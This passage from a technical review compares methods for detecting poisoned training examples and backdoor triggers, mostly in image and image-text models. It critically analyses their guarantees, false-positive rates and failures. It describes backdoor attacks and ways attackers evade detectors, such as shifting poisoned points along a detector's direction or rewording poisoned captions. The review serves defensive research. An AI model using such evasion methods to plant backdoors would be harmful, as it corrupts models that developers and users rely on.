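Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Its support is the set of training examples that have the property. A trigger's support includes all the poisoned examples.

To measure strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the training set. The output function g_φ(k) is the average result on examples with the feature when the subset contains exactly k other examples with it. The result is the model's margin, meaning its score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The k-strength is the improvement from adding one more such example:

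s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

For example, if the average margin on images with a red square is 2.0 when the subset contains 100 such images and 2.1 when it contains 101, the 100-strength of the red square is 0.1. In a test with a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the margin on poisoned images rose with the number of poisoned images in the subset, while the margin on clean images stayed level.

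If p examples are poisoned and each subset contains a share α of the training set, a typical subset contains αp poisoned examples. The formal assumption is that the trigger's strength at k = αp exceeds that of every other feature with the same support size by at least δ.

The justification is that a successful attack needs a strong trigger. The trigger should do little without poisoned examples and work well with all p of them, so its effect must rise steeply somewhere in between. But that doesn't guarantee a steep rise at αp, where the detector measures it. A natural feature might also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. This is less convincing for a developer who wants to keep the natural examples. The example Khaddaj and colleagues give of a strong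 feature is a rare dog breed, and deleting its pictures would do harm.

### From feature strength to a detector

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of every feature at once. For each training example, it fits a linear formula that uses which other examples were in the subset to predict the margin. Each formula has one weight per training example, so the weights for CIFAR-10 form a 50,000 by 50,000 table.

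A feature's strength is then roughly the average weight that its examples have on one another, minus the average weight that all other examples have on them. The poisoned examples should therefore be the group of p examples that support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring group is exactly the poisoned set if

δ > 2pC·ε^(1/2)·n^(1/4),

where n is the size of the training set, ε limits the mean squared error of the linear formulas and C is an unspecified constant. The proof treats δ as a total over the p poisoned examples, so the advantage per example only has to exceed 2C·ε^(1/2)·n^(1/4).

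Finding that group exactly is computationally infeasible, and the defender doesn't know p, so the practical version uses an approximation that the guarantee doesn't cover. It tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps examples in and out as long as this raises the score. It then removes the 10% of examples that appear most often in the resulting groups, with appearances in small groups counting more.

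Khaddaj and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared it with spectral signatures and inverse self-paced learning, a defence that assumes poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones. The last four columns give attack success rates. Where a defence was used, the rate was measured after removing the suspected examples and retraining the model.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
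|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
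| Clean-label, undistorted images | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted images | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The paper defines poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set. By that definition, a clean-label rate of 10% would put the trigger on every image in the target class, so the clean-label rates may instead be shares of that class.

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector stopped all eight attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did at least as well against six of the attacks and usually lowered accuracy less, so the new detector is clearly better only against clean-label attacks on undistorted images. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade their detector.

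The assumption failed for the second attack in the table. With 5% of the training set poisoned, a network trained on half of the data already learned the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned image changed nothing and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. An estimate based on the true poisoned set then ranked poisoned images above clean ones only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With subsets of 30% of the data, the figure rose to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by plotting the trigger's true strength, which a defender couldn't do without knowing which images were poisoned.

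The method also requires a lot of computation. Each experiment required training 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors because each model was a small network that trained in about 40 seconds. If each model needed an hour on its own processor, the same 16 processors would take about 260 days.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their setup, a fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean or poisoned, and the detector must determine which. In a poisoned set, each example comes from the attacker's distribution with probability γ and from the clean distribution otherwise. A detector has an error of α only if it is wrong with probability at most α for every allowed pair of clean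 and attacker's distributions. Random guessing has an error of ½.

In the definition, the detector receives a trained network and some clean examples, and must determine whether the network's training data were poisoned. But Pichler and colleagues prove the theorem for a stronger detector, which is given the training set itself and the exact distribution of clean data. The result therefore covers searches of the training set as well as inspections of the model. The theorem concerns whether the training set as a whole is poisoned, and a corollary extends it to individual examples.

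The theorem states that if an example can take infinitely many values, no such detector can guarantee an error below ½, even if the clean and attacker's distributions barely overlap.

Suppose there are a trillion possible pictures, all equally common in clean data, and the attacker draws from a secret set of a billion of them. A defender who examines 1,000 pictures will almost certainly find that they are all different and have no visible connection, whether all of them are clean or all come from the attacker. Knowing the clean distribution perfectly doesn't help, because the defender doesn't know the secret set.

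The exception is data with a very small "alphabet", meaning very few possible values for each example. Pichler and colleagues calculate how many training examples a detector would need, at a minimum, for an error of 10% when the distributions may overlap by 0.1%:

| Dataset | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST | 10^942 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^5 |
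| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |

A separate theorem gives a number of examples that guarantees success, unlike the minimum. That number is manageable only when each example has very few possible values. If there are ten possible values and the attacker replaces 10% of the examples, about 26,500 examples are enough.

The theorem is sound, but it requires a detector to work for every clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, and against every sufficiently different attacker's distribution, including ones that would plant no working backdoor. Real pictures have structure that a detector can use, and a real attacker needs the poison to work. Khaddaj and colleagues try to exploit the attacker's need with their assumption.

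Pichler and colleagues give an example of an attack that works and escapes detection. Their detector checks the data along one fixed direction. The attacker, who knows the direction, flips the labels of the poisoned points and shifts them so that their distribution along that direction stays the same. With about half of 150 points poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the detector's statistical test showed nothing unusual. A detector that checked other directions might have caught the attack.

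They say their result does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector must know or assume something about the attacker or the data. They also criticise defence papers for testing almost entirely on backdoored models and not reporting how often a detector flags a clean one.

### Could a trigger be hidden like a secret key?

These arguments are about what a defender with unlimited computing power could learn from the data. An attacker might also try to hide a trigger by making it too computationally hard to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe backdoored models that no efficient test can tell from normally trained ones, but in their setting the attacker runs the training.

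Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide a trigger this way. If the model learns from the poisoned examples which inputs count as triggered, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. In tests on four language models, both the attacker's model and the defender could learn one kind of secret rule, and neither could learn a harder kind. This gives defenders less reason to be pessimistic about reconstructing a trigger. However, the defender needs examples already marked as triggered or not, which is the information that a search of the training set is meant to find.

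*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also finds that defence is sometimes possible. In its setting, the attacker must use a strategy that works for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to searching a training set.

### RPP: a detector with a certificate

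Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, present what they call the first certified detector of poisoned training examples. Its main assumption is that a trigger makes a prediction unusually stable. Adding random noise to a clean picture should noticeably change the network's probabilities, but if the picture contains a trigger, the network should keep choosing the target class.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then makes three noisy copies of each training image. An image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the copies, and a low score is suspicious. The defender sets the threshold using a clean reference set. With 100 clean images and the standard setting of α = 0.05, the detector flags any image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest clean image. For CIFAR-10, training took about ten minutes on one processor, and scoring all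 50,000 images would take about 14 more.

Lin and colleagues state two guarantees. One is that the detector will catch a poisoned image if the trigger is large enough:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ·(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here ‖δ‖ is the trigger's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. p is the probability that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class, and q is an upper limit on that probability for the noisy image without the trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's score, estimated by the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the trigger's size must be at least 3.6. The certification procedure also sets an upper limit on the size, 4.7 in this example. A white 3×3 patch on a black background has a size of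 about 5.2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so it would fall outside the certified range.

The published proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It shows only that a trigger with a score of at most ζ must be at least this large. A larger trigger could still score above ζ and escape detection if noise disrupts it. On balanced CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 1 reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 77.4%.

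A defender also couldn't check the condition on a suspect training set, because the formula requires knowing the trigger and the target class. The formula can only describe attacks the tester already knows.

The other guarantee limits the false positive rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean reference images, or 6.0% with 100 images. A new clean image is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of clean scores, so it has a 6 in 101 chance of being among the lowest six. That chance is an average over possible reference sets, and the actual rate varies between sets of 100 images with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points.

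### Results on balanced and imbalanced data

Lin and colleagues find that imbalanced training sets are easier to attack. On a set of handwritten digits with one large class and nine very small ones, poisoning 18 images, or 0.3% of the training set, gave an attack success rate above 95%. Class imbalance also weakens detectors that rely on statistics about each class, while RPP scores every image separately.

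The table shows RPP's results on CIFAR-10 as detection rate / false-positive rate. Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

| Largest class ÷ smallest class | Small patch | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 98.5% / 5.9% | 92.2% / 6.0% | 89.0% / 10.4% | 96.1% / 19.6% |
| 2 | 96.7% / 3.2% | 87.4% / 4.9% | 86.7% / 11.2% | 95.6% / 16.9% |
| 10 | 96.7% / 3.2% | 82.4% / 3.3% | 82.6% / 12.5% | 83.7% / 20.1% |
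| 100 | 100% / 9.2% | 66.1% / 15.9% | 69.2% / 15.4% | 67.4% / 18.7% |
| 200 | 83.3% / 14.3% | 42.8% / 6.2% | 41.5% / 10.2% | 56.7% / 23.2% |

RPP handles imbalance better than the older detectors. At a ratio of 200, activation clustering found none of the poison from these four attacks, and spectral signatures found at most 9.5%. But RPP still missed more than half of the poison from both adaptive attacks at that ratio.

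The balanced results for Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are less impressive than they look, because these versions of the attacks were evidently easier to detect than those in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Activation clustering found 91.7% and 88.0% of the poison in the same test, but had found none in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps the difference arose because Lin and colleagues required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

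Lin and colleagues also tried to evade RPP with triggers smaller than 0.8. These triggers rarely worked on balanced digits at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, so the researchers poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set instead. RPP found 99.7% of the poison on balanced data and 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. Making a trigger larger doesn't always strengthen an attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows theoretically that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength in simple classifiers, and supports this with experiments on a deeper network.

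The false-positive rates are a more serious problem for the certificate. They exceed the 6% limit in most cells of the table and reach 31.2% in tests of a patch attack on four datasets. Some of the excess on imbalanced data came from using a reference set with a different mix of classes, but that can't explain the 19.6% rate on balanced data.

A likely reason is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the reference images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, which would make clean training images look suspiciously stable. Lin and colleagues confirmed the limit only on clean images held out of training, where this problem doesn't arise.

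### What a certificate promises

RPP's certified limit on false positives holds only if the clean training images and the reference images behave alike, and the results suggest that they don't. Even if the limit held, RPP would discard about 3,000 clean images from CIFAR-10 at a 6% false-positive rate. The limit also doesn't restrict how much poison the detector can miss.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives a different kind of guarantee, which covers missed poison. For instance, if each poisoned example independently has at least a 95% chance of being flagged, the chance of catching less than 90% of 500 poisoned examples is at most 8.2%. The paper states that this bound doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate after the model is fine-tuned. The 95% is also an assumption about the attack, and an adaptive attacker would try to make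 it false.

Certificates for the voting defence don't require anyone to tell planted patterns from natural ones, because they concern the model's predictions. They hold for any trigger, including a hat, as long as the attacker alters no more than a fixed number of examples. In Lin and colleagues' test with 50 models and nine altered labels, the method could guarantee correct predictions for only 56.2% of test images on balanced CIFAR-10 and 14.8% on the most imbalanced version. Nine labels is also far fewer than the 150 poisoned images in Qi and colleagues' main attacks.

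## Nine detectors compared in November 2026

A clean reference set lets a defender replace some of a detector's assumptions about clean data with real examples. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), a detector that compares every training image with such a set. They tested SCR and eight other detectors against twelve attacks on three image datasets.

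### How SCR uses its references

SCR needs a few verified clean images from each class, 30 by default. It first rebuilds the representation of each training image as a weighted average of the references with the same label. If z is the image's representation and c₁ to c_K are those of the references, then

ẑ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_Kc_K and r = z − ẑ,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. SCR fits the weights separately for each image. The residual r is the part of the representation that clean images of the class can't account for.

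SCR then looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It uses a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the residuals as coming from several overlapping groups, to estimate the shift's direction v and its strength. If the shift is too weak, SCR flags no images in that class. Otherwise, it scores each image by how far its residual r extends along v, in simplified form s = r·v, and flags images that score above a threshold set with the clean references.

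For example, suppose each representation has two numbers and a class has two references, at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A poisoned image at (4, 6) is best rebuilt with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give (4, 0) and leave a residual of (0, 6). A second poisoned image at (9, 6) also leaves (0, 6). The residuals no longer contain the natural difference between the two images, only the shared effect of the trigger. A clean image at (7, 1) leaves a smaller residual of (0, 1).

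An unusual clean image at (16, 0) lies beyond both references, so the closest average is (10, 0) and the residual is (6, 0). This residual is as long as those of the poisoned images but points in a different direction. With v = (0, 1), the two poisoned images score 6 and the clean ones score 1 and 0.

Yang and colleagues replaced each step with a simpler one to test whether the original step mattered. Scoring images by the length of the residual reduced the average detection rate from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Using only the closest reference reduced it to 18.1% on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100. In the example, the closest reference to (4, 6) is (0, 0), so the residual would be (4, 6), which includes the natural variation again.

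Class screening had little effect on detection but greatly reduced false positives. Without it, SCR flagged 47.1% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 56.2% on CIFAR-100 and 63.0% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. SCR fits the direction v to the images it is inspecting, so even in a clean class it finds a direction along which those images happen to score higher than the references.

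### The rivals and the results

The rivals SPECTRE, SCAn and Beatrix appeared between 2019 and 2022, as did confusion training. FLARE (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) needs no clean examples. PSBD, AGPD and SAM-Beatrix are from 2025 and 2026.

Yang and colleagues ran every test ten times and averaged the results. The table gives average detection rate / false-positive rate for each dataset. The last column counts the tests, out of 30, in which a detector found less than 80% of the poison.

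| Detector | What it looks for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | A shared shift away from clean references | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |
| SPECTRE | Unusual variation after whitening | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 11 |
| SAM-Beatrix | The same as Beatrix, in a network trained to tolerate small changes to its weights | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 14 |
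| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 16 |
| Confusion training | Labels that the network still predicts after training on random wrong labels | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 7 |
| PSBD | Predictions that hardly change when random parts of the network are switched off | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 12 |
| AGPD | Unusual directions in the gradients of internal activations | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 12 |
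| FLARE | A compact cluster across all layers | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 17 |
| SCAn | Two groups in a class, compared with normal variation | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% | 13 |

SCR found at least 98.2% of the poison in every test, while every other detector fell below 80% at least once on each dataset. SCR flagged nothing when Yang and colleagues ran it on the three datasets without poison, whereas SPECTRE and spectral signatures always remove some examples, even from clean data.

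SPECTRE's average false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 is probably overstated because of a misprint. In almost every other test, its figures are consistent with flagging exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned. Against COMBAT, a clean-label attack that poisons half of the target class, SPECTRE found 938 of the 2,500 poisoned images. If it flagged 2,500 images in total, the other 1,562 were clean, which gives a false-positive rate of 3.29%. The paper prints 32.90% and uses that figure in the average. With 3.29%, the average would be 0.6%.

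The averages also don't show how often detectors either succeed or fail completely. SCAn found at least 90% of the poison whenever it identified the target class, but failed to identify the class in 13 tests. The next table shows detection rates for four difficult attacks, in the order CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet. TaCT is the cover-image attack of Tang and colleagues, WaNet slightly warps the image, and BAAT is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a changed attribute of the pictured object.

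| Detector | Adap-Blend | TaCT | WaNet | BAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99 / 100 / 99% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| SPECTRE | 83 / 17 / 56% | 92 / 85 / 89% | 54 / 27 / 68% | 97 / 100 / 40% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64 / 79 / 29% | 91 / 18 / 79% | 64 / 32 / 51% | 91 / 98 / 90% |
| Beatrix | 41 / 14 / 7% | 47 / 3 / 35% | 58 / 14 / 6% | 90 / 94 / 0% |
| Confusion training | 0 / 99 / 85% | 83 / 95 / 100% | 97 / 0 / 100% | 100 / 98 / 0% |
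| PSBD | 90 / 10 / 3% | 98 / 3 / 9% | 99 / 56 / 4% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| AGPD | 97 / 94 / 98% | 95 / 0 / 98% | 99 / 100 / 83% | 0 / 0 / 97% |
| FLARE | 1 / 0 / 0% | 88 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| SCAn | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 90 / 100 / 98% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

AGPD's high score for Adap-Blend on Tiny ImageNet came with a false-positive rate of 33.4%, compared with 0.3% for SCR.

### SPECTRE's two results against Adap-Blend

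On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found 83.4% of the Adap-Blend poison in this comparison but only 6.9% in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. The experiments differ in at least three ways. Yang and colleagues used 500 poisoned images instead of 150, and a ResNet-18 network instead of the much smaller ResNet-20. They also gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, whereas in the earlier test SPECTRE had to select the class itself.

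Adap-Blend uses cover images that carry part of the trigger. Both experiments used one cover image for each poisoned image, so the proportion of cover images does not explain the gap. In the earlier paper, with 150 poisoned images, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67.3% without cover images to 37.1% with 100, 6.9% with 150 and zero with 200 or more.

The larger number of poisoned images probably helped, but it was not necessary. In the companion paper by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE found 90.2% of the original 150 when it used ResNet-18 and searched half of the classes.

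Confusion training changed in the other direction, finding about 96% of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10 in the companion paper and none here. The two papers' results don't contradict each other, but a detector clearly doesn't have one stable detection rate for a named attack.

### When poison outnumbers clean images

The poisoning rate is a simpler explanation for SPECTRE's 17.2% detection rate on CIFAR-100 than Adap-Blend's ability to evade detection. At 1% of the whole training set, the poison makes up half of the target class, so SPECTRE has no good basis for deciding which half is clean. It did much worse than chance, since flagging 500 of the class's 1,000 images at random would have caught about 50% of the poison.

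Some of SPECTRE's better scores are also no better than chance. The BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 poisons 5% of the training set, which adds 2,500 poisoned images to the 500 clean ones in the target class. Flagging 2,500 of those 3,000 at random would catch 83.3% of the poison on average, and SPECTRE caught 82.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack adds 1,000 poisoned images to a class of 500. SPECTRE had to flag 1,000 images, so it would have caught at least 500 poisoned ones however badly it ranked them. It caught 508 and flagged 492 of the 500 clean images.

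Without verified clean examples, a detector that splits a class into groups usually has to treat the larger group as clean. The clearest benefit of these examples is that SCR can compare each image with them, so it doesn't matter which group is larger.

The comparison is fair in that an attacker could poison most of a class, but it tests SPECTRE outside the conditions it was designed for. In a balanced dataset, the defender could also find these attacks by counting labels. For example, a CIFAR-100 class with 3,000 images would stand out when the others have about 500. A large class would attract less attention in naturally imbalanced data.

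### What SCR discards

SCR's false-positive rates are percentages of all clean images in the training set, but nearly all the false positives should be in the target class, since SCR leaves other classes alone. On CIFAR-10, the average rate of 2.0% amounts to about 960 clean images, or 19% of a class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the average rates of 0.4% and 0.2% each amount to more than 200 clean images, or over 40% of a class.

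The screen also seems to make occasional mistakes. Against TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, SCR flagged about 560 clean images on average. Each class has only 500 images, so at least some runs must have flagged images outside the target class.

Precision is the share of flagged images that are actually poisoned. It can be calculated from the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the number of poisoned images. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged about 491 poisoned and 505 clean images, a precision of 49%. For TaCT, it flagged 998 poisoned and about 2,900 clean images, a precision of 26%.

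The losses did limited damage to the retrained models. After SCR removed the flagged images, average attack success was below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the same number of images from each class at random, attack success stayed between 59.6% and 93.6%, so SCR's low attack success came from its choice of images. Accuracy on the target class did fall, and on CIFAR-100 it was 86.3% after SCR, compared with 89.9% when only the poisoned images were removed.

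The comparison covers a narrow set of attacks. Each has a single target class, and Yang and colleagues name attacks with several targets as future work. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. That threshold would have excluded the 150-image version of Adap-Blend, which succeeded 76.5% of the time with ResNet-20. The comparison also uses only small images, between 32 and 64 pixels across.

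All twelve attacks also predate SCR, so none of them was designed to defeat its residuals.

### What a clean reference set costs

A reference set of 30 images per class is small for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and so needs only 300 images. CIFAR-100 needs 3,000 and Tiny ImageNet needs 6,000, which is 6% of the training set in both cases. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need 30,000. Detection was worse with very small reference sets and improved little beyond about 30 images per class, though larger sets further reduced false positives.

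Someone also has to verify the images, and clean-label poison is very hard to see. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, cited in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

Suppose a clean-label attack has poisoned 10% of a class, and inspectors choose references from that class at random, rejecting 14% of the poisoned images and none of the clean ones. About 8.7% of the images they accept will be poisoned. On average, a set of 30 references will contain between two and three poisoned images, and the chance that all 30 are clean is about 6%. A developer could avoid this by taking references from a source the attacker couldn't reach, such as photographs it took itself.

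Detectors differ in how well they tolerate poisoned references. SCAn and Beatrix still worked when about a sixth of their references were poisoned. But Zeng and colleagues found that five other defences failed when less than 1% of their reference data was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. SCR's results are based on the assumption that its references are clean.

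SAGE is an attempt to make do with much less verification. It uses 20 verified clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two images that an inspector has confirmed to be poisoned. Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. This network never sees the suspect data, so the method doesn't depend on training to make the poison stand out. It then gives each suspect image i an estimated probability of being poisoned:

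ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j)).

The sums run over the 22 verified images. The label gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim is the cosine similarity between two representations, and τ sets how much extra weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images, 0.7 to two clean ones and 0.1 to the rest scores 0.93.

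Han and colleagues tested SAGE mainly on clean-label attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced attack success from as much as 100% to at most 5%. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of the 250 poisoned images, but removing them still reduced attack success from 30% to 10%.

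It was less effective against backdoors. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after applying each defence and retraining the model. Every attack poisons 10% of the target class. The three "Wicked" attacks use known triggers but select which images to poison, because some images strengthen a backdoor more than others.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
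|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE's low figures are misleading because it discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or above, but the three Wicked backdoors still worked between a quarter and a half of the time.

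The Wicked-SIG result is also a reason for caution about the November comparison. Yang and colleagues report that SPECTRE and confusion training each found more than 99% of the poison from the ordinary SIG attack at the same poisoning rate. The experiments differ in other ways, but choosing the poisoned images more carefully may be enough to defeat a detector that catches the standard attack. SCR has not been tested against these attacks.

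Finding even two poisoned examples can also take a lot of work. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to look at about 1,400 random images to find two. An earlier incident might supply examples with less work. The choice of clean examples matters too. In one experiment, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the verified clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random.

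Han and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, or the case where some images verified as clean are poisoned. They suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that two known examples would reveal little about the rest, though each poisoned image would probably then be less effective.

### Detection without verified examples

FLARE clusters the whole training set at once instead of searching class by class. For each image, it records the most abnormal value in every channel of every layer, then splits the images into two clusters. It labels as poisoned the cluster that holds together better when the density threshold rises, because poisoned images share a trigger and should lie close together. It leaves out as many of the last layers as necessary to stop clean images from splitting by class.

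This makes FLARE suitable for attacks without a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each class gets poisoned images from the previous one, and in an untargeted attack, the false labels are random. Hou and colleagues tested seven attacks of each kind on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. FLARE found at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in every all-to-all attack and at least 80.5% in every untargeted one, with almost no false positives. Confusion training found at most 15.5% in any of these attacks.

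FLARE also detected 92.1% of the Adap-Patch poison at a 10% poisoning rate. This is a weak test of an adaptive attack, because Adap-Patch is hard to detect only when the poisoning rate is low.

FLARE's average of 41.3% in the November comparison is far below the results Hou and colleagues reported. Lower poisoning rates probably explain part of the gap. Hou and colleagues tested rates down to 2%, and FLARE still found nearly all the poison. Yang and colleagues used 1% for most CIFAR-10 attacks, and FLARE found only 7% of the BadNets poison. But it found all the poison from one clean-label attack at 1%, so a low rate does not always prevent detection.

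At a 5% poisoning rate, FLARE detected 0.9% of the images poisoned by SSBA, which uses a different invisible trigger for each image, and flagged 49.7% of the clean images. Hou and colleagues report 99.98% detection for the same attack at a 10% rate. The most likely explanation is that FLARE selected the wrong cluster. It relies on compactness because it has no verified images to identify the clean cluster, but a natural group of clean images can also be compact.

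In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) search for poisoned data in training sets made up of image and text pairs. They use existing image and text encoders, networks that turn each item into a representation, so the defender needs neither verified examples nor a model trained on the suspect data. They reason that a small set of poisoned pairs must push the model in the same direction to have any effect, and that this should leave relationships among the pairs even if each one looks normal.

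TraceGuard measures six such relationships. One measure checks whether an image's caption resembles the captions of the ten most similar images. Others count repeated phrases, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%.

To decide how much to remove, the detector compares the average count among the most suspicious pairs with the average among the rest. It chooses the share p that maximises p × (difference − 2), provided the difference is at least 1. If the difference is 3.7 for the top 5% of pairs, 3.0 for the top 10% and 2.1 for the top 20%, the results are 0.085, 0.10 and 0.02, so it selects the top 10%. It can then revise the selection, for example by adding every pair that contains an unusual phrase common among those selected.

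Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard found an average of 98.4% of the poison and flagged 5.4% of clean pairs. The best of three rival filters found 46.9% and flagged 23.0% of clean pairs. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, although one of those 13 attacks had hardly worked to begin with.

A high detection rate did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate run, removing only the poison TraceGuard had detected left attack success at 79.0%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

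The effect of lacking verified examples is clearest on clean data. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on unpoisoned datasets, it removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the pairs from one source and 5.7% from another, so a developer could needlessly lose much of one supplier's data. SCR, which uses references, removed nothing from clean datasets.

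TraceGuard also missed small attacks. Against BadCLIP++, it found all the poison in the main test but none at the four poisoning rates tested below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time.

TraceGuard is the only detector in this section with results against attackers who knew exactly how it worked, and those results are mixed. When the attacker changed both the images and the text in BadCLIP++, using four alternative wordings, the detection rate fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. In an attack on image search, two alternative wordings reduced detection from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

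## The detectors on language-model training data

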